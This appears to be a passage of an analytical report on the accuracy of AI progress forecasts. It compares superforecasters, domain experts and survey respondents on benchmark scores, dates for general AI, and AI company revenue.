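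### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the two numbers, which seems to be a mistake.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. Afterwards the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate, as Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

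The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, which they would pay after those dates. Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. They also gave prizes for good written explanations, because they wanted participants to improve each other's forecasts as well as their own.

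Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good forecasts. This mostly failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The failure is useful for studying bias because it left two distinct sets of forecasts to compare.

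Participants debated 59 questions, but the institute counts 172, apparently because many had several target dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, defined short-term questions as those due in less than three years, so this report treats them as near-term.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Google had published Minerva's surprising score of 50.3% on MATH four months before the deadline, so participants had time to take it into account.

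### The AI forecasts

Participants forecast the best AI scores by June 2025 on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

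| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2025 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2025 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score, June 2025 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on whether each percentage is the probability of a score within some range around the result or the probability of a score at least as high as the result. Only the second would show whether the forecasts were too low or too high.

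A forecast for a benchmark score might be a bell curve centred on 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. This forecast would be too low if the result were 82% and too high if it were 58%, but it gives a probability of about 10% to a five-point band around either result. The probability of a score at least as high as the result differs greatly between the two cases, at 12% for 82% and 88% for 58%. If the result were exactly 70%, the band around it would still have only a 20% chance. If the superforecasters' 20.1% for QuALITY is the probability of such a band, it could therefore come from a forecast centred exactly on the result.

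The institute's summary doesn't define the percentages, but they seem more likely to be the chance of a score at least as high as the result than the chance of a score in a narrow band around it. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants gave five percentiles of their forecast, from the 5th to the 95th, on several of the tournament's numerical questions. If the benchmark questions used the same format, an analyst could estimate the first kind of chance without choosing a band. Also, 43.5% would be a remarkably large probability for a narrow band. Either way, the institute states separately that all three benchmark scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated, so only the size of the errors is in doubt.

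If the percentages mean "at least this high", subtracting them from 100% gives the outcome percentiles. For superforecasters, these are 0.91 on MATH, 0.93 on MMLU, 0.80 on QuALITY and 0.98 on the Olympiad. For domain experts, they are 0.79, 0.75, 0.57 and 0.91. On this reading, three results were large surprises for the superforecasters and one was for the experts, whose QuALITY forecast was nearly right.

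The percentiles also imply that both groups' median forecasts were below the result on every benchmark, and that both groups expected Olympiad gold later than 2025. Superforecasters gave gold by July 2025 so little chance that their 90% range began after that date.

The Olympiad result warrants some caution because that question could resolve this early only if progress was fast, whereas the three benchmark questions had a fixed date regardless of how fast progress was.

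On those three alone, the average outcome percentile was 0.88 for superforecasters and 0.70 for experts. If the benchmarks were unrelated and the forecasts were calibrated, averages at least that high would occur about 0.8% of the time for superforecasters and 12% for experts. But the benchmarks are related, and treating them as a single question raises those probabilities to about 12% and 30%. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress, and weak evidence that experts did.

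Participants also underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. For the most expensive training run by 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. By the summer of 2023, a training run had already cost more than the tournament's forecast. Teams that expected little growth had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that cheaper computing would offset the growth in model size. This error matters because it concerned spending rather than a test score, and because Metaculus forecasters had made the opposite error, overestimating the amount of computation in the largest training run by early 2023.

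Some participants knew that earlier forecasts had been too low, and Hadshar lists this among the arguments teams made for expecting advanced AI sooner. Others replied that this reasoning gave too much weight to the recent past. As with Hypermind's crowd after Minerva, knowing about earlier underestimates did not reliably prevent new ones.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Domain experts assigned the four AI outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate when experts forecast within their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

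Superforecasters and experts both did much better than members of the public. The institute put a subset of the questions to college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. It found that the graduates' accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, or around the 3rd percentile. So the equal scores of superforecasters and experts do not mean that the questions were impossible to forecast well.

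Very few AI experts may have answered the benchmark questions, so the results may be only weak evidence for giving experts more weight on AI. Hadshar's figures for two long-range AI questions include only five AI experts on one and nine on the other. If the benchmark questions had similarly few experts, one or two with unusually bold forecasts could account for much of the experts' advantage.

The AI experts may also have been an unusual group. The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about risks from AI, and asked applicants about their views on existential risk. People who believed that AI was advancing quickly were probably more likely to apply than the average machine-learning researcher. Their forecasts would look accurate in a period of rapid progress even if they had no special ability to predict it.

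### Simple rules and slow-moving questions

Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated trends. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these median forecasts did better than assuming no change, but no evidence that they did better than extrapolating the trend.

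We can infer little about AI from the success of the no-change rule. On MATH, the rule would have predicted that Minerva's record of 50.3% would still stand in June 2025. The best score by then was at least 94.8%, if the eligibility rules matched those of Barnett's Metaculus question. An average over 38 questions can hide an error of more than 40 percentage points on one of them.

Trend extrapolation would have done much better on MATH. At the pace Steinhardt had measured in July 2022, the best score would have reached 100% by late 2023. That was far too high for 2023, but at most about five points too high for June 2025. A median forecast below about 90% would have missed the June 2025 result by more than this crude calculation. However, this is only one benchmark, and it is a generous test of a steep trend because scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far the extrapolation can overshoot.

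### The opposite error on climate technology

Participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and on direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Both technologies are meant to limit climate change.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
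| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts had expected. The superforecasters predicted 32 times as much direct air capture as actually occurred, and the experts predicted 60 times as much.

The experts' medians were further from the result than the superforecasters' in both cases, whereas on AI the experts had been closer. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was so similar. It also weakens the case for trusting AI experts on the basis of these benchmarks, since favoring specialists in the same way would have made the climate forecasts worse.

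These results are strong evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate technology in general. In the same tournament, with the same incentives and much the same process, they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. If the problem were that people find it hard to imagine rapid technical change, they should have underestimated progress in both fields.

Participants could still have a bias specific to AI, but the comparison does not isolate one. The climate questions were about the cost of a product and how much carbon dioxide companies captured, while the main AI questions were about test scores. Someone has to finance and build a capture plant before it removes anything, whereas a new model can set a record the day it is finished. Participants may have underestimated technical performance and overestimated deployment in both fields. A fairer comparison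 would match AI benchmarks with laboratory records in energy technology, such as the highest solar cell efficiency, and business use of AI with the deployment of climate technology.

There are also only two climate results here, and both could have the same cause, such as a general rise in the cost of building energy projects. They show that optimism about technology can be badly wrong, but we can't estimate from them how often forecasts of climate technology are too high.

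### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the risk of disaster than about benchmarks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, but this does not by itself show that their estimates of the danger are too low.

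The institute found no such connection among individuals. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of several long-run risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This finding also weakens an argument for the opposite conclusion. In 2023, before any outcomes were available, the institute reported that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Some readers took this as a reason to trust the low estimates, assuming that people who predict forecasts well also predict events well. Judged by the outcomes now available, the more accurate forecasters did not give especially low estimates.

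Short-run skill may still be relevant to long-run judgment despite the lack of a correlation. A score on 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero even when a connection exists. The institute also measured accuracy across several subjects. Accuracy on AI alone might be more informative about AI risk, but four related outcomes are too few to measure it well.

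More fundamentally, benchmark errors do not settle the argument about risk because fast progress would lead to extinction only if very capable systems were dangerous and people failed to control them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, discusses a later study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields.

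Participants also said how their views would change if various events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to even the most informative of these questions would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. Sceptics who learn that AI is advancing faster than they thought can still believe that dangerous AI will take much longer to develop or that people will manage the danger.

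The tournament's errors bear more directly on forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI experts gave 9%. The superforecasters had given Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance before AI achieved it, so they have good reason to reconsider a forecast as confident as 1%. That error is a reason to be less certain about the date, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

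## Repeated surveys of AI researchers and the moving date of general AI

Until general AI arrives, observers can judge forecasts of its date only by how they change. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of comparable surveys. It asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The date by which they gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024.

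The date researchers predict for general AI can move between surveys because the question, the respondents or the year of the survey changed. Many people read a move to a sooner date as an admission that the previous date was too late, and they may be right.

### The four surveys

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should consider what is feasible, even if no one adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

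Each respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the date a typical respondent would give. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2045, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

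| Survey | Authors invited | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% date | All occupations automatable, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | Two conferences | about 700 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data differently, so a one-year difference between surveys means little.

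The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the most recent survey shows what AI researchers believed almost two years before its publication. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies.

### How the question changes the answer

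In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 2040 for the first group and 2057 for the second. AI Impacts gives the two versions of the question equal weight because it does not know which is more accurate.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. This gap makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, since machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue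 undisrupted. The question about all occupations also follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or predicted adoption instead of capability despite the instructions.

Neither effect explains why the HLMI date moved, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question in every survey. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, while the combined 2022 forecast was 37 years away. But the effects make it hard to say how large any error is. If HLMI arrived in 2035, the 2023 forecasts would have been 12 years too late by one question and 81 years too late by the other.

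Analysts also have to decide how to fit curves to the answers and combine them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-examines the 2023 data and recommends pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. An equal mixture of the two forecasts must have a 50% date between 2047 and 2116, so comparing a pooled date with an unpooled one from another year will show a large shift even if researchers' beliefs have not changed.

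### Forecasts of single tasks

In 2016, the surveyed researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and some of these forecasts can now be compared with events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 50% chance that AI would be able to write simple Python programs by about 2024, a high-school essay by about 2026 and a bestselling book by about 2049.

The Python question required concise, readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on computer code, was writing programs of this kind in 2021, about three years earlier than the survey had forecast. However, Codex's training data included many sorting programs, and a strict judge going by the question's exact wording might want evidence that it could work one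 out from the examples.

The essay had to earn a high grade in a history class and pass plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT made this look feasible by the end of 2022, and Grey and Segerie count it among the surprises. They can reasonably judge whether a chatbot can write a school essay, but they were also arguing that experts underestimate AI.

The Go question included a limit on training because DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, before the survey. Respondents had to estimate when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as a human professional plays, perhaps 50,000 instead of AlphaGo's many millions. Their 50% date was around 2034. A reader who overlooks the limit would think that experts expected AI to take almost two decades to do something it had already done.

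Some tasks took longer than expected. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. No laboratory had demonstrated this by then, and respondents in 2023 still expected it to happen sometime in the coming decade.

Nobody can fairly count the tasks that became feasible earlier or later than forecast, because AI Impacts did not appoint anyone to decide when a task had become feasible. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. They also define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration can prove that a task became feasible early, but the lack of one does not prove that the task was late, because laboratories may not have tried it. Any list of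 confirmed cases will therefore contain too many early ones.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation of all occupations. More distant dates naturally move further. The expected wait fell by a similar proportion for HLMI (from 38 years to 24, or 37%) and full automation (from 142 years to 93, or 35%).

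The task forecasts also fit poorly with the forecast for HLMI, which requires machines to outdo human workers at everything. In 2023, respondents expected machines to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years, reach HLMI in 24, and solve a famous unsolved problem in 27. Different people answered the different questions, but a single consistent forecaster would not expect machines to master every task only two years after learning to prove such theorems.

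### Why a date that stands still has moved

Suppose HLMI has a 2.8% chance of arriving each year. The total chance then reaches 50% after 24 years, so a forecaster who believes this in 2023 will give 2047 as the 50% date. If HLMI has not arrived a year later and the forecaster still believes in the same yearly chance, the date becomes 2048. After ten such years it is 2057. The date moves later because the years in which HLMI could have arrived early have passed, not because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about the pace of progress.

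Because of this survival effect, a forecast date should move one year later for each year that passes without the event, unless something makes faster progress more likely. A date that stays the same therefore already reflects an expectation of faster progress.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification, but it fits the early part of the survey forecasts. At 2.8% a year, the chance of HLMI by 2027 would have been 11%, and respondents in 2023 gave 10%. The next table applies the same assumption to all four surveys.

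| Survey | Wait until the 50% date | Implied chance per year | Implied chance of HLMI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 1.5% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38 years | 1.8% | 28% |
| 2023 | 24 years | 2.8% | 39% |
| 2024 | 18 years | 3.8% | 46% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. If researchers' estimate of the yearly chance of HLMI had stayed the same, the date would have moved to 2067, so they did become more optimistic about the pace of progress in those six years. Over the whole period, the same assumption would have moved the date to 2069, but it moved to 2042. That is a difference of 27 years, compared with 19 years between the first and last headline dates.

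The last column gives the implied chance of HLMI by 2040, which fell slightly between 2016 and 2022 even though the 50% date came closer. Researchers expected faster progress in each remaining year, but six years had passed without HLMI. The dates alone show three shifts towards faster progress, while the probability of HLMI by 2040 fell once and rose twice.

### Whether the revisions were predictable

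If a forecaster gives HLMI by 2040 a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next year, they already have a reason to say 40%. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event can change a lot, but they cannot know beforehand in which direction. If probabilities repeatedly drift the same way, that suggests people adjust too little to each piece of news and have to adjust again later.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but not to the 50% date, which the survival effect predictably pushes later.

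Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test from this rule. They measure the movement of a belief by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average:

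expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

People who overreact to news change their beliefs a lot without becoming more certain, while those who underreact become certain after changing their beliefs surprisingly little.

Across the four AI Impacts surveys, the probability went from 31% to 28%, then 39%, then 46%, a total movement of about 0.018. Uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.248 because the probability came closer to 50%. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty averages zero for a rational forecaster, but here it was about 0.05, since the rise in uncertainty adds to the movement.

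This excess is weak evidence of irrationality because a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average, over many histories. When a rational forecaster gives an event a 28% chance and then learns the answer in one step, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.32 if the event happens and falls short by 0.12 if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences average to zero, but neither is zero itself. An excess of 0.05 is well within this range.

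Even the rise from 28% to 46% is unremarkable. A rational forecaster who starts at 28% has up to a 61% chance of later reaching 46%. The limit is 61% because events must happen in 46% of the cases where the forecast reaches 46%, and 46% of 61% is about 28%, the original forecast.

A direct test for slow learning is whether each revision predicts the next. Four surveys provide three revisions, and so only two consecutive pairs to compare. The revisions were a small fall, a large rise and then a smaller rise.

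Researchers may also have revised their forecasts simply in response to major news. The largest revision came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those surveys. Researchers' expectations might still have been too low in 2022, but one large revision does not show that they had ignored earlier evidence.

### Who answered and what they understood by general AI

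The 2023 survey included authors from four more venues than the 2022 survey, so the date could have moved because different kinds of researchers answered. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at authors from the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

Geography can't explain much either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Even replacing all the others with people educated in Asia would have moved the forecast date by roughly 11 years, less than the 13 it actually moved.

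Falling response rates are harder to dismiss. If researchers impressed by recent progress are more willing to answer while others increasingly ignore the invitation, the forecast date will move closer even if nobody changes their mind. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no large bias among those who answered in 2023. There may also have been an opposite bias in 2024, because leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so researchers who see the newest systems first were probably underrepresented.

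Some other answers in the same surveys hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. If the later respondents had just been more excited about AI in general, these numbers should probably have risen too.

Asking the same people again is a better way to rule out changes in the sample. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that did this with some of the 2016 respondents. Their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change could be due to chance. The survival effect would account for three of the 14 years.

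Respondents to the 2019 survey nevertheless expected AI to manage several individual tasks earlier than researchers had expected in 2016. The paper reports that the forecast date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The 2016 survey gave the date as 2049, which would make the shift 15 years instead of 25. Either way, researchers expected faster progress on writing, probably because of the new language models, although the recontacted group did not expect general AI sooner.

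Comparisons with older surveys are even less reliable, because the definition of HLMI changed. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. The 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave a later date, 2061, but it required machines to beat human workers at every task, so the later date does not mean that experts had become more pessimistic. The paper notes that the less demanding definitions in earlier surveys should produce earlier dates.

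### Dates that moved both ways

Other forecasts of when general AI will arrive have not moved steadily earlier. Metaculus's median dates moved both earlier and later between 2025 and 2026. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. The words "after all" suggest that the group had returned to a date it had previously given up.

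These reversals are evidence against slow learning, which would produce further moves in the same direction. They could still be a sign of overreaction. If a forecaster's probability goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30%, its movement is 0.08 but its uncertainty ends where it started. A forecaster who did this habitually would fail Augenblick and Rabin's test over many questions.

Forecasts from detailed models are especially likely to swing when new data arrive. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing research experiments, an ability called taste. The best system did better than the experts, and scores had doubled every three months since December 2025. When the researchers put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

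One new measurement therefore changed the date by more than a year and a half. The researchers call the substitution naive, and their estimate is uncertain. The best system's multiplier, which compares its taste with the experts', was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, which much real research doesn't provide.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer questions in repeated rounds. This should eventually provide a better test of how forecasts change than surveys that sample different people each time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast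 date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

An 80% chance of general AI before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The expert panel's unconditional 50% date is therefore later than 2050, while AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 at the end of 2024. This is surprising because the panel's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, which should be easier for AI than every task. The difference may come from the question wording or the choice of experts, and it is a reason not to combine the two sets of dates into one trend.

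The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on a more specific milestone, when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts. They may have learned more from the intervening years, but the two projects had different participants, and confirming this would require repeated answers from the same people.

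## Forecasts made at the end of 2024 for the end of 2025

Late in 2024, when many people thought AI progress might be about to stall, the website AI Digest worked with the AI Futures Project to survey its readers about the coming year. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Respondents could forecast the best scores on five benchmarks, the danger ratings OpenAI would give its models in four areas, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology, all for the end of 2025.

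### People who already expected fast progress

The survey had 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, so its version of HLMI is easier to reach than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Even so, the respondents expected much faster progress than the average machine-learning researcher. They were also more worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

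This makes the survey useful despite its unrepresentative sample. The superforecasters of 2022 may have underestimated AI because they doubted it would advance quickly, but such doubt can't explain an underestimate by people who expected machines to outdo human workers within five years. If even they had underestimated progress, readers would have reason to adjust enthusiasts' forecasts as well as sceptics'.

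Accurate forecasts from this group would show that some people can predict benchmark scores, but not that researchers or superforecasters had stopped underestimating them. Although 421 people answered, they all forecast the same few outcomes, so one unexpected model release could make most of them wrong at once.

### The benchmark results

Three of the benchmarks test computer work related to AI research. In RE-Bench, a system tries to improve code for seven machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution by a human expert. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python software projects. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The other two benchmarks are OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

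| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of those were only slightly above it. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least four of five would fall above it 19% of the time. The errors were also much smaller than the 37.6-point error Hypermind's crowd made on the first MATH result.

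Epoch originally reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and described the forecast as fairly close. Correcting the result to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error. It's also unclear how far any OSWorld score can be compared with the forecast, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of them depend on live websites. The RE-Bench result may be too low, since it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two newer models that might have done better.

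The forecast for Cybench was the worst of the five. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Binksmith and colleagues had also given them an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the American government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

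About a third of the people who answered each benchmark question also gave a valid 80% range. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result; the lowest share was 70%, on Cybench. The ranges did better than the Metaculus forecasts that Dillon examined, which were overconfident. Five outcomes are too few to establish that the respondents were calibrated, but the ranges show no sign of general overconfidence about benchmarks.

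Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI Futures Project suggests that the good benchmark forecasts "naively" indicate that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. This inference is weak because respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think that tests are a poor guide to when machines will be able to do everyone's job.

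### How o3 changed the forecasts

On 20 December 2024, three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Only respondents who answered after the announcement could take this result into account.

The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median among people who answered before o3 was announced was about 30 points too low, while the median among those who answered afterward was about 10 points too high. Before 2024 was over, o3 had already beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, and a different mix would have produced a different combined median.

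The forecasts before o3 resemble those made before Minerva's jump on MATH. FrontierMath was less than two months old and every score on it was close to zero when o3 raised the record by more than 20 points. Many of the respondents who answered after o3 forecast scores that were slightly too high, as Steinhardt did after Minerva.

Part of their overestimate probably came from the way OpenAI measured the score. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while the survey's final result came from Epoch, whose tests gave o3 at most 18.7%. Epoch's analyst also admits he overreacted. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and would have considered even 75% reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. A problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it.

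The announcement may also explain why respondents expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents argued that scores tend to rise quickly from there to the maximum. But o3 had made up to five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only scores from a single attempt. The best eligible score in December was 62%, so forecasters who started from 71.7% were about ten points too high, which is more than the final error of seven points. Others started from the original figure of 55%. A forecast of 88% was ambitious in any case, since all the models Epoch had tried on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

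The timing also affects comparisons between forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3 was announced. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, who answered afterward, came 10th and 16th. All three scored above average, but each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a question where he had overestimated progress. That question was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Kokotajlo and Larsen.

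### The revenue forecast

Respondents made their largest error in forecasting the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but most of that was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which had grown considerably by December. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. To see how much of the miss came from the old figure, the forecast can be split into a starting point and a growth rate:

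16 ÷ 4.7 = 3.4.

The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 40%. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

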